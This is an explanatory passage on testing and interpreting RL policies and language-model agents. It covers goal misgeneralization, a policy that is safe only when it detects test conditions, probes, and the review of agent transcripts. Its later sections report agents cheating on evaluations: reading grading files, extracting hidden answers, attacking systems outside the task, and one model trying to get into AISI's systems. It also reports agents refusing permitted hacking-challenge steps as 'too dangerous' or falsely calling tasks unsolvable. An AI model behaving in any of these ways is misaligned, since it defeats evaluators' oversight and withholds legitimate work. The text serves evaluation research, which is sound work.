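Shah, Varma and colleagues independently reproduced the CoinRun result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They also found that an agent trained with coins spread across the rightmost 20% of the level could collect coins anywhere.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained their own agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and holes rather than from seeking the coin. Its paths gave clearer evidence of its goal than its score did. In one run, it jumped repeatedly against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind it.

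The researchers also built an agent that used images, but no rewards, from 50 of the new levels to produce two possible versions of the goal. A person chose one version by looking at two pictures. After training on that version, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the substitute goal is also best for the true one, as in a maze with the cheese in the corner. In a *distinguishing* level, some policy that is best for the substitute goal does badly on the true one.

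Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and 1% of training mazes are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, even if it fails in all of those mazes. If training can stop at any policy within 0.02 of the best average reward, it may stop at this one. The mouse will do far worse in a building where the cheese is usually outside the corner. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and in CoinRun, making 2% of levels distinguishing made a large difference.

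Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training with regret, which is how far the agent's reward falls short of the best policy's reward on the same level. During training, an adversary searches for the levels where the agent's regret is highest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. They prove that a policy within ε of the best possible result against a perfect adversary is also within ε of the best average reward on any mix of the available levels.

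In experiments, existing regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralization better than standard training, but not always. The approach also requires a simulator that can produce levels where the goals lead to different behavior, and a reward that is correct in those levels.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained a much larger set of agents, 108 in all, to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Twelve learned a single goal, and the other 96 then trained on a second one, which was sometimes the same object. The researchers put every agent in mazes with two objects, with 100 runs for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

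These agents were fairly consistent in which object they chose when two were in the same maze, although nothing in training had taught them to prefer one over another. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found in their second maze, so an inspector can't assume that all agents will resolve this kind of ambiguity the same way.

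Goals learned in the first stage of training also persisted after the second. An agent that learned to find diamonds and then crosses might seem to seek only crosses until a diamond appears. Brown and Young's model predicts such preferences from the sequence of training tasks, with good accuracy even for types of sequence it was not fitted to. The mazes were small, but the result is a good reason for inspectors to ask for a policy's full training history, not just its final task.

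### How to design a test under changed conditions

The coin, maze and wall experiments all follow a procedure that inspectors can use on other policies:

1. **List the rival explanations.** Include every explanation that fits the runs so far and would matter if it were true. Anything that always accompanied the reward in training could be what the policy is really following.
2. **Find a situation in which they predict different actions.** Write down the predictions before running the test.
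3. **Check that the agent has the necessary skills.** If a character has never needed to move left, it may pass a coin because it can't turn back.
4. **Run the test and record the path.** Use several different layouts, and change as little else as possible.
5. **Update the list and repeat.** A surprising result may suggest an explanation that nobody had considered.

For CoinRun, the predictions might look like this:

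| Situation | Seeks the coin | Runs right | Heads for the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin beside the end wall | Goes right | Goes right | Goes right |
| Coin on a ledge halfway along | Goes to the ledge | Passes the ledge | Passes the ledge |
| Permeable wall, coin elsewhere | Goes to the coin | Goes through the wall | Stops at the wall |

The inspector cannot tell the three explanations apart using the first situation, however often it is repeated. The second situation rules out one explanation, and the third distinguishes between the other two.

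Some tests separate goals much better than others. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiment, the program that only moved right missed 44.5% of the randomly placed coins, and their improved agent missed 28.3%. If these rates are typical of running right and seeking the coin, one miss raises the odds that an agent runs right by a factor of only 1.6. If the agent does run right, an inspector would need about 38 runs on average to reach the odds of 9.5 to 1 that a single miss gave in the earlier example. The inspector can avoid most of those runs by putting the coin where a character running right would almost never touch it.

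The second maze shows why step 5 matters. An agent that chooses a yellow gem over a red line may be seeking yellow, avoiding red, or heading for the unfamiliar shape. The inspector could next offer it a yellow line and a yellow gem. If it still chooses the gem, a preference for yellow can't fully explain its behavior.

Inspectors can also automate part of the search. The adversary that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use in training could look for levels in which a finished policy has high regret. The inspector would then have to watch the runs in those levels to see whether the policy was incompetent or competently doing something else.

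### Changing the actions instead of the situation

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, disturb the policy's actions to find out which features of its behaviour affect its success. Their method works as follows:

1. Let the policy choose an action, add a small random shift to it, and carry out the shifted action.
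2. Record the states, actions, shifts and total reward for many runs.
3. Fit a simple model with one cause and one effect. The effect is the total reward, and the cause is a summary of the states and actions during the run.
4. Adjust the summary until the simple model responds to shifts in nearly the same way as the full system.

For a robot that plays table tennis, the summary might give the most weight to the angle of the bat just before it hits the ball. An engineer would then know which part of the swing to work on.

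If many summaries fit the same data, any one of them would be a doubtful explanation. Kekić and colleagues prove that for a certain class of systems, at most one summary makes the simple model match exactly, apart from changes of scale and starting point. In practice the match is approximate, so the proof doesn't fully cover the summaries people will use. In tests on a pendulum and a table-tennis robot, the method revealed patterns and biases in the policies' behaviour.

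The method explains why the reward rises or falls, but not what goal the policy is pursuing. If the researchers slightly shifted the CoinRun agent's moves but left the coin at the right-hand end, they still couldn't tell whether the agent was pursuing the coin or just moving right.

### What a finite set of tests cannot settle

In February 2026, a paper applied this kind of argument to tests of whether an AI system is *aligned*, meaning that it follows the intended goals and rules. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, uses θ for a hypothesis about how a system behaves in all possible situations. Two hypotheses are **behaviourally equivalent** under a test if they give the same probability to every set of results D that the test could produce:

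P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D)

His theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The possible hypotheses include policies that respond to information associated with the test.
3. Two different hypotheses agree in all the tested interactions but differ in others.

So no test limited to those interactions can show which of the two hypotheses is true. The proof multiplies the probabilities along each recorded interaction, as in the argument about identical records. Every term is the same under both hypotheses, so the products are too.

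The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, that two hypotheses match throughout the test and differ outside it. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a particular policy is to have such a rival. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional, not universal, and says that tests can still find failures and measure behaviour under the tested conditions. The second assumption is a reminder that a policy may respond to signs that it is being tested.

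He illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that crosses a grid containing lava. All 1,000 test layouts had visible guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts did. One policy avoided lava everywhere, while the other took a safe route when it detected guardrails and a risky shortcut when it did not.

| | Failures in testing | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids lava everywhere | 0.009% | 0.024% |
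| Relies on guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Each figure comes from 100,000 runs. A bound calculated from the test runs would have been very reassuring for both policies, and it would have been correct for layouts with guardrails. If the second policy stayed safe in every layout with guardrails, it must have failed in about 97% of the layouts without them.

### Two replies

One reply is that simpler explanations should get more weight from the start. An inspector doesn't need to give "seeks the coin" and "seeks the coin except on Tuesdays" equal odds. If the inspector starts at 1,000 to 1 against the exception, a thousand runs that fit both explanations equally well will leave the odds there, and that may be good enough. This is a strong reply to rival explanations invented just to fit the record.

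The argument from simplicity is weaker against rival explanations that are also simple. "Runs right" is at least as simple as "seeks the coin", and the agent learned something close to "runs right". What counts as simple also depends on the network and its training, not on how few words a person needs to describe it. The differing results on colour and shape suggest that people shouldn't trust their intuitions about what is simple for a network. Experiments like Brown and Young's could eventually provide better starting odds.

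Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a different objection to relying on simplicity, but it applies to separating a goal from the planner that pursues it. It doesn't prevent an inspector from using simplicity to predict a policy's actions in new situations.

The other reply is that varied tests rule out many rival goals at once, including some that nobody has listed. An agent that reaches coins above, below and behind it can't just be running right, heading for the wall or climbing to the highest platform. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Amin and Singh showed that observing optimal behaviour in a wide enough class of environments resolves the ambiguity between rewards that lead to different behaviour.

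No finite set of tests covers every condition, but inspectors can specify what remains uncertain by listing the features that never varied and comparing that list with the conditions where the policy will be used. In Santos-Grueiro's example, the list would have included the guardrails, and testing a few layouts without them would almost certainly have exposed the shortcut.

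## Checking an explanation against the policy itself

Someone with access to the policy can test an explanation with evidence that the paths don't contain. They can give the policy a description of a layout without guardrails and see which action it chooses, whereas someone with only recordings would have to find or build that layout. They can also copy the policy into a form that people can read, or examine the activity inside its network as it chooses an action.

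### Copying a network into a decision tree

**Distillation** means training a simple model to imitate a complicated one. Unlike the reward trees in the fast-jet study, a distilled tree gives the action itself. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which adapts DAgger to this purpose. The neural network plays the expert and the tree plays the learner:

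1. Let the network act for a number of runs, and record its action in every state it visits.
2. Give each recorded state a weight, equal to the gap between the Q-value of the network's own action and the lowest Q-value there.
3. Draw a training set from the record, so that states with larger weights turn up more often.
4. Fit a decision tree to that set.
5. Let the tree act for more runs, and add the states it reaches to the record, along with the action the network would have taken in each.
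6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times, and keep the tree that does best in separate tests.

The weight in step 2 is almost the same as the HIGHLIGHTS formula, so most of the tree's questions concern critical states, which keeps the tree smaller. In the Atari game Pong, with the screen reduced to a short list of numbers, VIPER matched the network's perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes (questions and endpoints), while plain DAgger needed 7,967.

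A tree of 769 nodes is still a lot to read, and VIPER's tree for HalfCheetah had 9,757. Forcing the tree to be small can make it less faithful to the network, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree that approximates the network poorly will also perform poorly.

### What fidelity measures

Researchers usually judge a copy by its **fidelity**, the share of tested states in which it chooses the same action as the network. Fidelity counts every disagreement equally, although some matter far more than others. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an example similar to the one below.

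A robot starts in the middle of a long corridor. A side door near the left end leads to a prize of 30 points, and the right end has a prize of 29.5. The expert walks left and goes through the door. A copy that always walks left agrees with the expert everywhere along the way except at the door, which it passes, so it earns nothing. Another copy earns 29.5 by always walking right, even though it disagrees with the expert almost everywhere.

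Fidelity also depends on which states the researchers test. In Santos-Grueiro's lava example, every test layout had guardrails. A tree fitted to those runs could not include a question about guardrails, because they were always present. It might agree with the guardrail-dependent policy in every test state and still give a short, sensible rule that is wrong wherever the guardrails are missing. Researchers can add invented states to the record and check the network's action in each, but they have to think of states where the rule fails.

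### Reading and proving what a tree will do

Suppose the can robot's tree first tests whether the battery is below 20%. If so, the robot recharges. If not, the tree tests whether a can is in view, and the robot searches or waits accordingly. The first test doesn't involve the room, so a reader can see that the robot will recharge at 5% battery in any room, even a basement it has never visited, whereas no set of runs could establish this.

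Software can extend this kind of reasoning to larger trees and to the consequences of their actions. Bastani and colleagues tried this on a simplified Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a ball in play. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that never missed the ball in 50 runs of 250 steps each. By the formula for clean runs, those results alone would give an upper bound of about 5.8% on the failure rate.

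The researchers then wrote the game's physics and the tree as a set of linear equations and inequalities. They wanted to prove that every ball falling from the upper half of the screen comes back up within 40 steps. If so, the paddle never loses, because the same result applies to each later fall. A program called a solver searched all possible starting states for an exception.

The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues could fix this either by adding one question at the top of the tree or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, the solver proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

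The original network did not have this fault, though the researchers say they cannot know whether it has others. The proof therefore applies only to the tree, and anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the tree instead of the network. The proof also needs a correct description of the environment. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the Atari version of Pong, so they could not prove that the 769-node tree always wins.

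Newer software can sometimes check a policy without first turning it into a tree. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a program that builds only the states a trained policy can reach, which can leave a model small enough to check even when the full one is too large. Any proof still applies only to patients in the model. If the model discharges them too early, as the simulator that Ji and colleagues examined did, the proof may be a poor guide to real patients.

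### Sepsis trees that agree with doctors

In *From Black Box to Bedside*, Lan, Yu and Charles trained neural networks for sepsis treatment on the MIMIC-III hospital records, then distilled them into shallow trees with a fidelity of at least 0.998. The networks' agreement with clinicians rose from 0.231 for the basic version to 0.906 for the best one, and their estimated value did not fall.

The rise in agreement came from behaviour cloning, a change made to training before distillation, which penalises the network for departing from the clinicians' choices. The rise therefore shows that the penalty worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the policy's decisions are good. A policy that copied the clinicians perfectly would score 1.0 without improving on the care they already give.

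Agreement does make the policy easier to evaluate from old records. If matches are independent, about 14% of 20-decision records would match the policy throughout at an agreement rate of 0.906, and practically none would at 0.231.

At an agreement rate of 0.906, the policy would also differ from the doctors in about two of those 20 decisions, and these differences need the closest review. A shallow tree could help clinicians find the branches that depart from usual care and ask which patients reach them, provided the tree is also faithful to the policy in those cases.

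### Fitting a separate copy to each phase of a run

A simple model may fit parts of a policy's behaviour well even if it fits the whole badly. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato applied this idea to a trained HalfCheetah policy in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (March 2026). They recorded 5,000 steps, grouped similar postures together, and chose the number of groups that made the next group easiest to predict. This gave ten phases, such as landing on the front leg or leaning back before a jump.

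The runner usually went through the phases in a fixed order, but after phase 5, when it was in the air, it returned to the start of the cycle 276 times and entered a longer cycle 244 times. For each phase, Yasui and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the force at each joint by adding up contributions from the runner's height, angles and speeds. The speed at which the body was tipping made a larger contribution before the longer cycle. They conclude that the policy switches between cycles according to this speed.

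That explanation is plausible and easy to test, but the study doesn't test it. The paper describes the phases as something the policy acquired "internally", but its analysis uses only recorded states and actions. The phases may come largely from the body and the ground, since anything that runs by jumping has to land before it can jump again. The fitted models also explain only 61% to 90% of the variation in the joint forces, depending on the phase, and are least accurate at the moment of landing.

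### Defining a behaviour without running the policy

With access to the policy, an inspector could give the network the same airborne posture twice, changing only the speed at which the body is tipping, and compare the forces it chooses. Another proposal from March 2026 offers a general way to set up such comparisons. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, define a behaviour as any function m that turns a policy π into a number, with higher numbers meaning more of the behaviour. For tailgating, their example is

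m(π) = average over o in D of [1 − π(slow down | o)]

D is a fixed collection of situations in which the car is close to the one ahead. Suppose it contains three situations, in which the policy slows down with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The tailgating score is the average probability of not slowing down, (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.9)/3 = 0.4. The inspector only has to read the action probabilities from the network, so computing the score requires no simulation or random sampling.

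To compare two situations that differ in one respect, an inspector can subtract one probability from the other:

m(π) = π(a | o₁) − π(a | o₂)

If o₁ and o₂ show the same junction, with a red light in o₁ and a green light in o₂, and a is braking, a score near zero means the light makes little difference to the car's braking there.

Rachum and colleagues also built a measure of risky driving from six situations in which a simulated car's action led to a crash two steps later, and tracked this score during training. Because the score is calculated directly from the network's settings, researchers could in principle calculate how much each training record raised or lowered it. Rachum and colleagues explain how to adapt three existing methods for this purpose but do not apply any of them.

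A score of this kind is reliable only if the situations in D are well chosen. One car may pull out to overtake 20 metres behind a lorry, while another waits until it is 10 metres behind. If D contains only the 20-metre case, the second car will seem not to overtake. A policy may also do something senseless in a situation it would never reach by itself, which changes the score but not how the car drives in practice. Because the score doesn't account for how often situations arise, a risky-driving score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the car crashes on half its journeys.

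### Finding the cheese inside a maze network

An inspector can also look at a network's **activations**, the numbers it calculates between its input and its output. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese had always been within a five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner.

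The researchers first studied the mouse's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so anyone who concluded from a few runs to the corner that it ignores cheese would usually have been wrong. The researchers could predict its destination with 82.4% accuracy from three measures of distance. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after they controlled for the length of the path.

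About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, each laid out like a coarse map of the maze. The researchers looked through them and found 11 in which the high values followed the cheese when it moved. To test whether these grids affected the mouse's choice, they replaced the 11 grids with the values the network had computed for a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the most likely action at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in only 11%.

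They then changed one number out of 32,768, setting one point in one of the 11 grids to a high value. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to steer to places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than any of the edits, so the 11 grids cannot be the whole mechanism.

These experiments support a more detailed explanation than the paths alone did. The network had learned to respond to both the cheese's position and the corner, and which had the stronger effect depended on the maze.

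### Why a Sokoban agent paces

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible. Researchers studied a trained agent that sometimes walks in a small circle before touching any box, although it loses a tenth of a point with each step. A viewer might well call the circling indecision, as people did when they watched the best Frogger agent hop back and forth between logs.

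In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) suspected that the circling gave the network time to work out a plan. To follow the plan, they trained a **probe**, a simple model that reads a particular fact from a network's activations, to predict which way each box would later move. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, was 86.

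When the agent began to circle, the plan that the probe extracted scored 51, worse than the usual 68 for that point in a game. The plan then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar moments when the agent wasn't circling.

Two interventions gave stronger evidence. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first six steps while the network kept computing, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also replaced individual circles with standing still for the same number of steps, and in at least 60% of levels the agent then followed its original path for 30 steps or more.

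This explanation does not cover every circle. Some seem accidental, and once the agent has made the puzzle unsolvable, it circles until time runs out. In a recording, those circles could look just like the useful ones.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a similar agent acts on its internal plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then edited the agent's activations so that a probe would output "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they used untrained probes to make edits of similar size. The results below are for edits to the last of the network's three layers.

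| Intended effect | Success with trained probes | Success with untrained probes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way round | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way round | 80.6% | 4.1% |

### How internal evidence can mislead

A probe can find information that the network hardly uses. Another probe from Taufeeque and colleagues predicted which way the agent itself would move from each square. It did this fairly well, with an F1 score of 72, but when the researchers edited the activations to change the predicted direction, the agent's action changed to match in only 7.1% of cases, compared with 49.3% for the probe that predicted box movements.

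Bush and colleagues had far more success with edits to the agent's own route, but they used simpler levels and edited several squares at once. Taufeeque and colleagues used hard levels and edited only the current square, and they suggest that the rest of the network's activity may have contradicted their edits. An inspector should therefore ask what the researchers changed, and in which situations, before accepting that a network does or doesn't use a piece of information.

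The two groups also disagree about how the agent arrives at its plan. Bush and colleagues watched the plans develop and thought the process resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, rejecting poor routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compares the values of several plans, though they have little confidence in that negative result. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) has since explained much of how the network represents and extends its plan.

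### Larger networks

The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 1.29 million parameters, while the largest language models have trillions. Nobody can fully explain how one of those larger models reaches its decisions, and two leading research teams have turned to more limited aims. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe this change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey (December 2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now puts more of its effort into work that could improve safety within 18 months.

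Cammarata is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that people can now understand most of the individual units in models with up to trillions of parameters. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, researchers would still have to explain how the units combine to produce a particular decision.

One of the more practical approaches is to translate a model's activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first describes activations in text, and the second tries to rebuild them from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which encourages descriptions that carry information about the activations. It does not directly reward descriptions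 that people will interpret correctly, so a fluent description could still mislead them.

In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, text descriptions of the model's activations helped researchers find cases in which the activations indicated that it was being tested, although its output did not mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt. Anthropic now uses tools that translate activations into text as a basis for monitoring models in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

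## Reading the transcripts of language-model agents

Researchers cannot yet use a large language model's activations to explain each of its decisions, so evaluators mostly judge language-model agents by what the agents write and do. Evaluators read the agent's **transcript**, which contains its instructions, messages, written reasoning, tool calls (such as commands it runs on a computer) and the results of those calls. The model is still a policy, whose state is the text so far and whose action is the text it writes next. Developers train it first to predict text and then partly by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding code that passes tests.

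### What changes when the path is text

The sepsis records had at most 20 steps each, whereas *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that take thousands of actions and write millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) on a single task. A reader cannot plot such a run on a map or take it in at a glance.

Reviewers often have no expert trajectory to compare with an agent's transcript. They may have a written solution to the task, but a programming problem can have many good solutions, so an agent that departs from the written one hasn't necessarily gone wrong.

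Reviewers need to know all the rules to decide whether an action broke one. Some rules come from the benchmark, which supplies the tasks and grading, and some from the company that made the model. Others come from the **scaffold**, the software that gives the model its tools and returns their results. Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent was told.

Even a full transcript can leave out some of what an agent did. If an agent runs a script, the transcript contains the command and whatever the script printed, but may not show which files the script opened. *AgentSpy* (2026) presents a tool that also records network traffic and the requests that each program makes to the operating system. Among runs that passed every test, 18% included activity unrelated to the task, and in 7% the agent read the grading files. An agent that opens a grading file may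 not use what it finds, so reviewers still have to check what it did next.

### A review in order

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the evaluation group METR and several other organisations have written a guide to this work, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). A review that follows its advice, and that of Kirgis and colleagues, could go like this:

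1. **Decide which behaviours to look for.** "Did the agent cheat?" is too vague. "Did the agent open a file containing the hidden tests?" is something a reader can check. The purpose also determines which mistakes matter. Someone looking for deleted databases can check every flag by hand, so the main danger is missing a case. Someone estimating a rate has to worry about false alarms too.
2. **Sample runs, including successes.** Read some transcripts in full before automating anything. Besides a random sample, include long and short runs, runs that ended in an error, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut.
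3. **Have a language model flag passages.** Give it the rules of the task and examples of what does and doesn't count. Require it to cite the passage, because models sometimes report content that isn't there.
4. **Have people check some flagged and some unflagged runs.** They should not know what the model decided.
5. **Report rates, along with the reader's error.** Give separate rates for successes and failures. If an agent passes 600 of 1,000 runs but cheated in 90 of those passes, its honest success rate is 51%, not 60%. If it cheated only in runs that failed anyway, the cheating did not inflate its score.

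Dubois and colleagues illustrate their guide with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges that agents attempted ten times each. Scores were lower than expected. When the researchers read some low-scoring runs, they found agents refusing key steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so the researchers defined four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and had a language model sort the transcripts.

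On 400 labelled samples, the model detected refusals with an F1 score of 99.8 out of 100 and picked the right category 99.0% of the time. The check also found agents that gave up by claiming the challenge was unsolvable, and the researchers widened their definition to include them.

Accuracy is likely to be lower in other reviews, because refusals are fairly easy to recognise and the researcher who labelled the runs was also developing the automated reader. The team also compared the revised version with the same labelled runs. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a final check on runs that were not used to refine the definition, because a definition can come to fit its own examples too closely.

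### When most flags are wrong

An automated reader can be quite accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 2% of 10,000 runs, and the reader catches 90% of those cases but wrongly flags 5% of the clean runs. It will flag 180 runs correctly and 490 wrongly.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
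| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags (about 27%) are correct, because clean runs are so much more common that the 5% flagged by mistake outnumber the 90% of real cases that are caught. The share of runs flagged, 6.7%, is also more than three times the true rate.

METR (2025) released MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts labelled for cheating and other behaviours that can make test results unreliable. When set to wrongly flag 5% of clean runs, the best automated readers caught 80% to 90% of the real cases.

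If reviewers know the reader's error rates, they can correct the total:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%, which is correct. But when the behaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. If the reviewers assumed a rate of 4% instead of 5%, they would get 3.1%, and if they assumed 6%, they would get 0.8%.

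People could instead read all 670 flagged runs and confirm the 180 real cases. The 20 missed cases are harder to find, because only about one in 470 unflagged runs contains one. If people check 100 unflagged runs, they will probably find no cases. By the formula for clean runs, the rest could then still contain up to 275.

As with human viewers, a transcript reader's misses are easier to estimate from known cases. AISI did this for its own reader in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, using cheating that people had found by hand. The estimate may therefore not hold for less obvious cases. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Docent, a transcript-reading tool from the research organisation Transluce, and had people check a sample of the flagged runs, which measures false alarms but not misses.

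AISI calls its cheating rates lower bounds because the reader may have missed some cases. That holds only if false alarms are rare, and AISI revised its reader several times to reduce them. In the example above, the raw share of flagged runs would be far higher than the true cheating rate.

The instructions given to the reader also affect the result. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to answer "cheating" whenever it is unsure. This is sensible if people will review every flag, but otherwise the doubtful cases will raise the reported rate of cheating.

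### How accurate automated readers are

Language models can judge transcripts, and benchmarks now compare their judgments with human labels. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) tested 12 of these judges on more than 1,300 runs by web-browsing agents. Experts had labelled each run for success, unintended side effects and unnecessary repetition. The judges' labels matched the experts' more often when the judges were given simpler descriptions of the runs than earlier methods had used. Fixed grading rules, which many benchmarks rely on, marked as failures many runs that the experts considered successful.

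*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) does the same for agents that operate phones. Its annotators could watch a video of the run and compare screenshots from before and after each step. They also recorded whether the task was possible, which matters because it would be unfair to mark an agent as failing a task that couldn't be done.

Judging safety is harder than judging success. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 existing models on 7,369 transcripts from six benchmarks, asking each model whether the agent had behaved unsafely. The two best general models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had average F1 scores of 84 and 83, but scored only 52 and 56 on one benchmark, OpenAgentSafety.

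Part of the difficulty is knowing which rules apply. An agent may be free to delete files in someone's personal workspace but need permission in a shared one. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a small model to choose the relevant safety rules before judging the transcript. It averaged 88 but scored only 63 on OpenAgentSafety. Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, raised the model's average but lowered its OpenAgentSafety score from 72.

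F1 scores are hard to compare across benchmarks because they depend on how common the behaviour is. The reader in the worked example scores 41 when 2% of runs contain the behaviour, but would score 92 if half of them did. One of the six benchmarks, AgentHazard, contains only unsafe runs, so a judge that called everything unsafe would score 100. Before relying on a judge, an inspector should look for its catch rate and false-alarm rate on runs like the ones under review.

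METR is cautious about its own results for a similar reason. MALT includes only 103 natural examples of agents bypassing a task's constraints, and many of its other examples come from models that researchers had told to misbehave, often in obvious ways. A judge that does well on these examples may miss subtler misbehavior.

Some critics object that automated judges only replace one evaluation problem with another, since someone now has to evaluate the judge. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps. The refusal study supports their reply, but the OpenAgentSafety scores suggest that recognising a behaviour can still be too hard for a judge when the behaviour depends on context.

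Test designers can sometimes do without a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants ways to cheat in a set of computer tasks, so that software can detect when an agent uses one. Detection is reliable for the planted cheats, but reviewers still have to read transcripts to find others.

### Successes that involved cheating

In these studies, **cheating** means getting a better result by exploiting a flaw in the test or breaking the rules of the task. AISI uses the word without implying that the model meant to deceive anyone.

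The clearest example of how much this can matter comes from METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Reviewers found that the model had cheated on some tasks. In one, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

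| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which were the most informative. Counting it as failure is also flawed, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

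GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, but other models also cheat on long tasks. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of an earlier METR report, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

AISI found that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable. Common methods included searching the internet for the solution and attacking computers that were not part of the task. One test was impossible to solve because of a mistake in its setup, so a score would have shown only an ordinary failure. But the model had kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

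Cheating rates can differ widely between models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

Small gaps in this ranking mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom is far too wide to be chance. But the rates were measured only in these scenarios, and METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A company should therefore also read transcripts from its own tasks.

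### Faulty tasks and harmful steps

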